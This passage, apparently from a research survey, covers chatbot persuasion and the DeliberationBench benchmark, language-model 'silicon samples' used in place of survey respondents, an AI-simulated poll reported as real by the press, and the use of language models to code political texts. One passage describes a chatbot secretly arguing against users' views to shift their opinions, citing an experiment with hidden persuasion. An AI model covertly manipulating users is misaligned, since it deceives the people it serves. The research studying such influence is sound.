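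These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that the most persuasive chatbots make the most inaccurate claims, because a knowledge test covers only the claims researchers chose to include. A user might correctly learn that crime has fallen and also pick up a false statistic about sentencing that isn't on the test. To check for this, researchers could identify the inaccurate claims in each conversation and ask the user about them a week later.

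The choice of topics probably helped the chatbots too, because vaccines and climate change, like past claims of election fraud, have had extensive news coverage and fact-checking. Search engines now often show AI summaries, so repeating the trial would partly compare one AI system with another.

### When influence is acceptable

A chatbot that changes someone's mind by explaining what a tax proposal would cost has arguably helped that person. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, preferably one that does not depend on their own politics. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a standard. The organizers of such a poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. People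 who disagree about what the participants should conclude may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals and were encouraged to treat the model as a discussion partner, while the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. For example, if support for nuclear power rose after deliberation, it should also rise after conversations with the chatbot.

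The two sets of changes were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such association among the people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most aspects of the conversation.

In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was about the same and opinions overall were slightly more spread out, although the difference in spread from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

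The benchmark's main weakness is that it compares outcomes, while the case for deliberative polls rests on how they are run. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate basic income at 8 out of 10 and the other half at 2. The chatbot secretly argues against each user's view, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and moves the two groups' ratings to 7 and 3. The average rating is still 5, and opinions have moved closer together, as they tend to in a deliberative poll. The benchmark would give little reason for concern, although the users never knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Someone could try this, because one of the 65 proposals is a grant of $1,000 a month to every adult.

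Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar outcomes do not prove similar causes, and they advise against training models to match the polls. A chatbot might also differ from a poll for good reasons, such as having newer facts. The researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll. The benchmark is more useful for finding cases to investigate. An evaluator would have good reason to read the transcripts if a model moved its users away from the result of deliberation on a question in which its developer had a financial interest, such as whether chatbots may use people's past conversations without telling them.

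## Using language models in place of survey respondents

Recruiting thousands of people, as Velez and colleagues did for their persuasion experiment, is expensive. Some researchers and companies try to avoid this expense by having a language model answer questions as if it were the public. They call the result a silicon sample or a synthetic sample, and often call the simulated people "digital twins". Pollsters are interested because ordinary surveys have become hard to run. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview.

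### How a silicon sample works

A researcher takes one participant from a real survey and turns the person's background into a short description, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." The description ends with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and the researcher records how likely the model is to continue with each candidate's name. After doing this for every participant, the researcher combines the results and compares them with the real answers:

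simulated Republican share = sum over all backgrounds of (share of voters with that background × model's probability of a Republican vote for that background)

The real survey supplies the share of voters with each background, because the people whose writing trained the model are not typical of the electorate. The model supplies the probabilities, and if those are wrong, even a perfectly representative list of backgrounds will not correct them.

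Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced this method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, they used up to ten facts, including party, ideology, race and church attendance.

| Election | Real Republican share | Simulated Republican share | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
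| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so the 2020 election tested it on an event it had not seen. The model predicted more individual votes correctly that year than in the two earlier elections, but its estimate of the overall vote share was the least accurate of the three. Both can happen if most of the wrong predictions favour the same candidate.

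Vote choice was also easy to predict, since the prompt included each person's party. The model matched the 2020 votes of 97% of strong partisans and 53% of independents, the latter about the same as a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict. They recommended silicon samples mainly for preparing studies of real people, such as by testing question wordings.

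The best-known critique is "Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data? The Perils of Large Language Models," published in Political Analysis in 2024. The study gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate groups such as Muslims and the Republican Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than real answers and made partisans look more hostile to the other side than they are. The study also estimated how ratings depend on traits such as age, race and income. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different answers in April and July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model.

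GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 are long out of date, but newer models still have the main problem. A silicon sample can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

### Four things a simulation might get right

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle and colleagues ask researchers to state their target of inference, the wider conclusion a test result is meant to support. For a silicon sample, the target could be a population average, a difference between groups, individuals' answers, or the effect of an experimental treatment.

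Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and a researcher simulates support for a new tax.

| | Simulated support | Real support |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 90% | 65% |
| Party B | 10% | 35% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The overall figure is exactly right because the errors for the two parties cancel out. But the simulated gap between the parties is 80 points, when the real gap is 30. A newspaper could safely report the overall figure, but it would mislead readers if it described each party as almost unanimous.

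The same simulation does fairly well on individuals. If each simulated answer depends only on the person's party, it matches the real answer 62% of the time (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35). A simulation that reproduced both parties' real rates, 65% and 35%, would match only about 55% of individuals (0.65² + 0.35²). Guesses are right more often when they lean heavily towards the more likely answer, but this also makes each party look more uniform than it is.

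This conflict also arises with real data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared answers from three models and six prompts with those of 340 Americans. Some prompt changes made the models' answers match more individuals but made the overall distribution of answers less accurate. The study covered only two questions, so it doesn't show how often this conflict occurs.

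#### Population averages

Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulation they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 percentage points but varied a lot between questions.

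| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Party preferred for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The simulation did best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and that people answer largely by party loyalty. It did worst on Venezuela, where the US operation took place after the model's training data ended. Clients would therefore get much less accurate answers to new questions, where they need a simulation more than they do on Trump's approval, which dozens of polls already measure. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the extra people came from the same model.

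Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a stricter test by the same researchers on the 2026 midterms. They used a newer OpenAI model to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. They fixed their forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the forecasts could not have drawn on the results. The table compares the forecasts with polling averages from the day they were fixed.

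| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Real polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation, but 14 races are too few to be sure that they would do better next time. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 6.4 points for the polls and 8.3 for the simulation. Much of the difference came from the simulation's stronger Republican lean, which averaged 5.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the polls. Without the average lean, the errors would be √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls and √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 for the simulation.

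The researchers had also adjusted the simulated voters to match the 2024 results and current national figures on party identification. A useful comparison would therefore be a simple forecast that shifts each state's 2024 result by the national change in party support. If that forecast did as well, the language model would have added nothing. Verasight sells surveys of real people, which gives it a commercial interest in the outcome, but fixing the forecasts in advance left little room to favour one side.

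#### Differences between groups

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

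Morris and colleagues found the opposite error for parties. Their simulation pulled each party towards an even split, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Their Senate forecasts got the direction of most group differences right but also understated their size. Researchers therefore can't correct a silicon sample by assuming that it always exaggerates.

The way researchers collect the answers may explain part of this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model's separate answers do not behave like random draws from the group it is meant to represent. A model might correctly state that 65% of a party supports a tax, but answer "support" nearly every time when told to be a member. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for probabilities. But they estimated party, ideology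 and past vote with separate statistical models, which may have produced too many people with unusual combinations, such as Republicans who voted for Harris.

Accuracy also varies between ethnic groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singapore, cites earlier research in which simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. An average for the whole population can hide these differences because a small minority has little effect on it.

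#### Comparing models with the World Values Survey

Researchers can also compare a model's own answers with those of whole countries. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. The benchmark measures how likely a model is to give each possible answer, averages over several wordings, and corrects for a tendency to favour particular answer words. It then compares the model's distribution of answers with each country's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

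Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, so the results are now of historical interest. On whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Averaging over different phrasings mattered because small changes in wording could alter the answers. LaMDA, another Google model, answered a question about family differently depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

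This comparison shows which country a model's default answers resemble on a given question. It does not show that the model could stand in for Russians in a survey. Testing that would require telling the model to answer as particular Russians and comparing its answers with theirs.

#### Individual answers

Researchers might want to predict an individual's answers to survey questions that the person skipped. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models some of each person's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to different questions. The models were right 52% of the time. A conventional statistical method trained on answers from the same population was 6 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy ranged from 67% for attitudes to parties to 23% for sovereignty, one of the main issues in Taiwanese politics.

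Simulated respondents can match real survey totals on each question and still combine answers unrealistically. For example, a simulation could match the share of Americans who support gun control and the share who oppose abortion, but pair the two views far too often. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how close each real person was to the most similar simulated one across all their answers. On two American surveys, six models generally did worse than a crude method that used the real totals to draw each answer independently of the others. The crude method needs real survey data, but the comparison shows how far the simulated people were from real ones.

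*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study that found that digital twins, which imitate specific people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

#### Effects of a treatment

A campaign might want to try a message on simulated voters before paying for an experiment. The tests above don't show whether this works, because they compared answers to survey questions, not changes caused by a message. A simulation can match the answers and still get the change wrong. If a message raises real support in party A from 65% to 80%, the simulation that starts at 90% cannot reproduce the 15-point rise, because it can rise by at most 10 points. Simulated voters might also change their minds too easily, because developers train models to respond to whatever is in the prompt.

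A fair test would use experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, with the predictions fixed before anyone saw the results. The experiment by Velez and colleagues would be a good candidate. A model that learned from earlier persuasion studies might predict the effect of the open conversation quite well but greatly overestimate the effect of eight weeks of hidden remarks.

### Correcting a simulation with real interviews

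A researcher can use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which can also correct labels that a model gives to political texts. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

Here f(X) is the simulated answer for a person with background X, and Y is a real answer. The first sum covers all N simulated people. The second covers the n people the researcher interviewed and gives the simulation's average error for them.

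Suppose 60% of 100,000 simulated people support a tax. The researcher then interviews 400 real people chosen at random. The simulation had predicted that 58% of those 400 would support the tax, but 50% do. The prediction was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%.

The correction removes the simulation's average error, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the simulation predicts individual differences well enough. With many more simulated people than real ones, the variances (the squares of the standard errors) are approximately

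interviews alone: Var(Y) ÷ n

with the correction: Var(Y − f) ÷ n

The correction therefore helps only when the gap between real and simulated answers varies less from person to person than the real answers do. In the two-party example, the variance of the real answers is 0.25. If the simulation assigns a probability of 0.9 to everyone in party A and 0.1 to everyone in party B, the variance of the gap is 0.29. Although the simulation's average is exactly right, using it with 400 interviews would raise the margin of error from 4.9 to 5.3 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore it.

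A refined version of the method gives the simulated answers less weight when they predict the real ones poorly. With the best weight, the proportional reduction in variance equals the square of the correlation between real and simulated answers. That correlation is 0.3 in the example, so the variance falls by 9%, and 910 interviews give the same precision as 1,000 without the simulation. Halving the number of interviews would require a correlation of about 0.71.

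Saving 90 interviews may not be worth the trouble. Morris and colleagues put the cost of their 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each, so 90 would cost roughly $400. In this example, a pollster could get the same gain by weighting the results by party, as many already do, because the simulated answers contain no information beyond party. Simulations are more likely to save money when interviews are expensive, as with doctors or members of parliament, and when the model can predict differences that ordinary weighting misses.

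The correction also depends on the quality of the human sample. If the 400 interviewees are unusually interested in politics, the corrected figure will be biased too. And a researcher who wants separate estimates for Malays aged 35 to 44 still has to interview enough of them.

### A simulated poll in the news

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit, promoted a maternal health campaign using polling simulated by Aaru, an AI company. The nonprofit's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it.

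Heartland Forward disclosed this at the end of the document, in a section explaining that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". The section says the method is not subject to bias and calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate", but gives no error rate. A press release from Heartland Forward called the method a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which could easily lead readers to think that adults had answered questions.

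Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited "new findings by Aaru" that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Weatherby and Recht pointed out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the story did not originally mention that a computer had simulated the answers. Axios later added an editor's note and described Aaru as an AI simulation research firm. Another Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), repeated the 88% figure as a fact about Americans and attributed it to the nonprofit without mentioning the simulation.

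One published figure shows how misleading the word "poll" can be. The document states that nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. These respondents were simulated, so nobody reported anything. The figure could be a reasonable prediction, but health officials who wanted to know how common complications are would do better to consult medical records or ask people.

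The same campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters that July. Axios' *Poll* (2026) gave the dates, sample size and margin of error, and reported that 77% thought maternal health in America needed to improve. That figure doesn't confirm or refute the simulated poll's 88%, because the questions were different. Asking the real voters some of the simulated poll's questions would have tested the simulation's accuracy at little extra cost.

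### Pilot studies and published polls

Simulation is most defensible when researchers use it to prepare a study and then ask real people. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on an experiment in which GPT-3 listed words describing Democrats and Republicans. Researchers could use such a list to find answer options they had missed. Bad suggestions would do little harm, because the human survey would show which options matter. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from Prolific, a company that recruits human participants. After comparing simulations with 996 Americans, its researchers recommended simulations for exploratory work but not as a substitute for measurement.

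Even pilot studies can go wrong if researchers rely on simulated numbers. The 2024 critique calculated how many partisans a study would need to detect the rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. It got 33 from the simulated answers but about 300 from the real ones, because real people vary more and the real change was smaller. A researcher who trusted the simulation would have run a study far too small to detect the rise. Simulations can also fail to show that a question is confusing. In an early test by Morris and colleagues, simulated people almost never answered "don't know" to a question about local zoning rules, although real people did.

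Three of the researchers who introduced silicon samples, Argyle, Busby and Gubler, now emphasize caution. They had earlier advised validating a model in every study that uses one, and in *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* they apply that advice to simulated people. A theory of human behaviour assumes that people share some stable process, but the process that produces a model's answers differs between models and changes with updates.

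The strongest defence of publishing simulated results is that ordinary polls also depend heavily on statistical models. Few people answer, pollsters weight the responses of those who do, and the polling averages for the 2026 Senate races were off by 6.4 points. A simulation might one day be more accurate. But interviews can reveal an unexpected change in opinion, and a simulation can reflect such a change only if information about it has already reached the simulation another way. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, excludes simulated ones partly for this reason. It also warns that simulations may share errors and may draw on earlier polls, so averaging them with real polls could count old information twice.

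The Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) adds that polls give people a voice in politics, so asking them matters even if AI gets better at imitating their answers. This is a good reason not to call a simulation public opinion, but it doesn't rule out publishing the result as a forecast. Axios could have written that "an AI simulation predicts that 88% of Americans would call maternal mortality a serious problem", and added how far the same system's predictions had been from the results of recent surveys on similar questions. If Aaru could not supply that error figure, editors would have had little reason to print the 88%.

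## Using language models to code political texts

Political scientists also use language models as research assistants. A researcher who wants to know whether one party's speeches are more populist than another's may have 50,000 speeches and no budget for people to read them. A language model can label them all cheaply, but its mistakes can make the parties appear to differ when they do not.

### From a codebook to a finding

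The researcher starts with a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to handle doubtful cases. A codebook might define a speech as populist if it sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. For each speech, the researcher gives the model this definition and the text of the speech, and asks for a 1 if the speech is populist and a 0 if it isn't.

The labels then go into a statistical analysis. To compare two parties, the researcher might use logistic regression:

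log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × party

Here p is the probability that a speech has the label "populist", and "party" is 1 for the first party and 0 for the second. If β is positive and larger than chance would likely produce, the researcher reports that the first party is more populist. Readers of the article see β but rarely see the speeches, so they have to trust the labels.

### Agreement with human coders

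An early study, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), made it look reasonable to trust language models with coding political texts. GPT-3.5 coded 6,183 tweets and news articles, for instance by whether they treated content moderation as a problem or a solution. Its labels matched those of trained research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than Amazon Mechanical Turk workers' labels did. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost.

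Two runs of GPT-3.5 at a low temperature gave the same label 97% of the time, while two research assistants agreed 79% of the time. This comparison makes the model look more reliable than it is, because two runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. On the simple task of deciding whether a text was relevant, GPT-3.5 was right 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one coding task from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts per task. The three also coded the same texts themselves, without discussing them, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works with any number of coders.

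On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts. Recent models agreed with the researchers more than paid crowd workers did.

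These results show that recent models can match careful people who work from the same written instructions. But the three researchers had no training or practice on the tasks, so the results don't show that models can match a trained team. On one task, judging whether a parliamentary speech is emotive, the researchers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Nakamura and colleagues also wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, so the instructions may suit language models. Their main findings did, however, hold for three other studies with original codebooks.

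### How 96% accuracy can produce a false finding

Agreement figures do not show whether a model makes more mistakes on one party than on another. Suppose two parties have given 1,000 speeches each, and 200 of each party's speeches are populist. A model flags all the populist speeches. It also wrongly flags 10% of party A's other speeches but none of party B's, perhaps because party A often mentions "the people" in ways that are not populist.

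| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Populist speeches, correctly flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Other speeches, wrongly flagged | 80 | 0 |
| Share the model reports as populist | 28% | 20% |
| True share | 20% | 20% |

The model made 80 mistakes in 2,000 speeches, so it is 96% accurate, but its labels show an 8-point difference between two identical parties. A standard significance test treats the labels as correct, so it would put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at well under one in a thousand. Collecting more speeches would make the false result look even more certain.

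If the same 80 mistakes were split evenly, 40 in each party, the model would label 24% of each party's speeches as populist. The estimates would overstate how common populism is but correctly show no difference between the parties. Mistakes can also shrink a real difference. If 30% of party A's speeches and 20% of party B's are populist, and the model misses half of the populist speeches in each, the estimates are 15% and 10%, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

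*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check a model's error rate within each category and how its errors affect the final analysis, instead of relying on average accuracy. In this example, they would also have to check each party separately, because the model wrongly flags only 5% of non-populist speeches across both parties, which looks harmless. If they read 100 random speeches from each party, about eight from party A and none from party B will have the wrong label, which is enough to reveal the problem.

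### Wrong conclusions in 37 coding tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 coding tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

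They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. Their overall measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, it is

(26.3% false differences + 31.7% missed + 4.3% reversed) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%

GPT-4o had the lowest rate. The smallest models reached about 50%, little better than the 53% that random labels would produce. Rates also varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on political ideology.

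The 31% does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. Some of the errors are small. For example, a result with p = 0.04 under human labels and p = 0.06 under model labels counts as a missed difference, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the 5% significance threshold but were still substantial for results far from it.

A dishonest researcher could do much worse by reporting only a combination of model and prompt that gave the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

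The models in this study are now old, but newer ones may not solve the problem. Gemma 3 27B led to wrong conclusions 33% of the time here. Nakamura and colleagues tested it alongside other models and found that recent medium-sized and large models, including GPT-5.5, performed similarly. Repeating the 2,361 tests with current models would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

#### What reduced the risk

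| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a model with about 70 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | Wrong conclusions fall from about 50% to about 31% |
| Pick the model that does best on human-coded texts, instead of always using GPT-4o | Wrong conclusions fall by about 4 points |
| Use 100 human labels and no model labels | False differences fall to about 10% |
| Use 1,000 human labels and no model labels | Wrong conclusions fall to about 20% |
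| Correct the model's labels statistically, using human labels | False differences fall to about the intended 5%, but missed differences rise by up to 60 points |

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices, such as adding examples or detail, made little difference once they took accuracy into account. A better prompt can still help by making the labels more accurate.

Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. This seems to conflict with the finding that models and people struggle with the same texts, but they had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. That left perfect agreement on many tasks, so agreement varied little and a link would have been hard to detect. They are still right to advise against treating high human agreement as proof that a model is safe to use, since the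 invented model above could mislabel party A's speeches even if every human coder found them easy.

### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers can use a random sample of human labels to correct the model's labels. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) do this for regressions on labelled texts, with a method they call design-based supervised learning. It uses the same idea as prediction-powered inference, which can correct a simulated survey with real interviews.

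First, the language model labels every speech. The researcher then draws a random sample of speeches for experts to code, and records the probability that each speech had of being chosen. Next, a simpler statistical model learns from this sample to predict the expert's label, using the language model's label and other facts such as the party. It predicts each speech's label from expert-coded speeches in other parts of the data, so that no speech helps to predict itself. Each speech then gets a corrected label:

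corrected label = predicted label + (R ÷ π) × (expert's label − predicted label)

R is 1 if an expert coded the speech and 0 otherwise, and π is the speech's probability of being chosen. For speeches that no expert coded, the corrected label is the prediction. For expert-coded speeches, the method enlarges any error in the prediction, because each of these speeches also represents others that nobody checked.

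In the example with two parties, suppose experts code 100 random speeches from each, so π is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the predicted label be the language model's own label. The experts will typically find about eight wrongly flagged speeches from party A. Each of these gets a corrected label of

1 + (1 ÷ 0.1) × (0 − 1) = −9

This lowers Party A's total by 10 for each of the eight speeches, from 280 to 200, or 20% of its speeches. Party B's total stays at 200, so the false difference disappears. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels. A label of −9 has no meaning on its own for a single speech, so a journalist cannot use the method to find out whether a particular speech was populist.

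The experts could just as easily have drawn five or eleven of the wrongly flagged speeches, so the estimate for party A has a margin of error of about 5 points. With the 100 expert labels alone, the margin would be about 7 points. This approach avoids false differences between the parties, but with a margin this wide it would usually miss a real gap of 4 points.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on real data. In a set of 500 texts, a model's labels for misinformation were 78% accurate, but the share of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence intervals from these labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the average bias was close to zero and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

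#### Assumptions and costs

The correction works even if the language model is badly biased, provided that every text has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for expert coding. A researcher who skips long or confusing speeches breaks this condition. The full set of texts must also be available at the start, so the correction may fail for speeches from a later campaign. Egami and colleagues tested a version for labels that the regression is meant to explain. A study of whether populist speeches win votes uses the label as a cause, so it needs a different method.

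The method also treats the experts' labels as correct. If the experts make the same mistakes about party A as the model, the method will not remove the false difference. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) makes the related point that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction can fix a badly defined concept.

Experts' time is the main cost, and once a researcher has paid for it, the model's labels may add little. In the misinformation test, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with expert labels alone to 4.3, about as much as 35 extra expert labels would. In another test, where the model was 61% accurate, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. This helps explain why Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone often did as well as a correction or better. As with simulated surveys, the correction is worth using only when the model predicts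 well and human labels are expensive. Researchers should decide whether to use it before seeing the results, since deciding afterwards would let them pick the answer they prefer.

### The codebook or the usual meaning of a word

A model can give the right label without following the codebook. People often call a politician populist for promising cheap petrol, though the definition above requires an attack on a corrupt elite. The everyday meaning and the codebook's definition may give the same label on most speeches, so accuracy won't show which one the model used.

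In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped definitions between labels to separate the effect of definitions from that of label names. For example, a codebook might give the definition of a march under the label "rally". They used three political datasets that Halterman and Keith (2024) had prepared in *Codebook LLMs* for testing models on real codebooks.

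| Texts | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% |

The remaining answers were either other labels or invalid. These figures are for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Training it further on human-coded examples increased how often it kept the original meaning by 8 to 29 points, but did not make it follow the definitions more often.

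The test is somewhat unfair, because a human assistant might also assume that a codebook with swapped definitions contained a mistake. Larger and newer models may do better. But a researcher whose definition departs from ordinary usage should still check whether the model follows it. One simple way is to replace "populist" with a meaningless label such as "L007", keep the definition, and see whether the results change.

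Coding can be unreliable because the codebook is incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit or shift blame after European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The team had probably settled some questions in discussion without writing down the answers, so a model given only the codebook would lack them too.

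Tai and Li propose reading five to ten texts from each common type of error to decide whether the model, the codebook or the human label is at fault. Researchers should rewrite a rule only if most of those texts show the same flaw in it, and then test the new wording on texts they have not used before. Clearer rules can help people as much as models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer.

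Some texts stay ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for these. If 170 of 1,000 speeches are clearly populist and another 60 are ambiguous, the populist share is between 17% and 23%. Comparing the labels from several models is an easy way to find likely borderline cases, but people still have to check a random sample, because the models may all assign the same wrong label.

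Many published studies do much less than this. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models for 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of them coding texts. The papers identified the concept being measured with only a word or short phrase for 29 tasks, and reported no validation for eight.

### Letting another team repeat the work

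Even a careful study can be hard to repeat, because the model may change or disappear. In March 2025, Bisbee and Spirling counted four new versions of ChatGPT since the previous July (*No Big Deal*, 2025). *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of political science, concludes that exact reproduction is often impossible. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep. They may lose little accuracy by doing so, since open models performed about as well as commercial ones in the tests by Nakamura and colleagues.

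Overton, Robison and Sheneman (2025), in *TaMPERing with Large Language Models*, recommend documenting decisions about the task, model, prompt and evaluation. Their recommendations, the advice of Baumann and colleagues, and the gaps that Desai and colleagues found suggest keeping the following records.

| Record | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| The texts or their identifiers, and how the researcher selected them | Start from the same material |
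| The codebook, the full prompts and all revisions | Apply the same definition |
| The exact model version, provider, dates and settings | Rerun the model if it still exists |
| The model's raw answers, the rule for turning them into labels, and all refusals | Find errors introduced after the model answered |
| Every model and prompt tried, and the reason for the final choice | See whether the finding depends on that choice |
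| Each human coder's labels, and each text's chance of selection | Recalculate agreement and any correction |
| The final labels and the analysis code | Reproduce the regression without the model |

Refusals need particular care in politics. If a model refuses to label speeches with hateful language and one party uses more of it, dropping those speeches will make that party look milder than it is. Yet Desai and colleagues reviewed 50 tasks and found that researchers had explained how they turned answers into labels in only six, and had often left unclear how refusals might affect the results.

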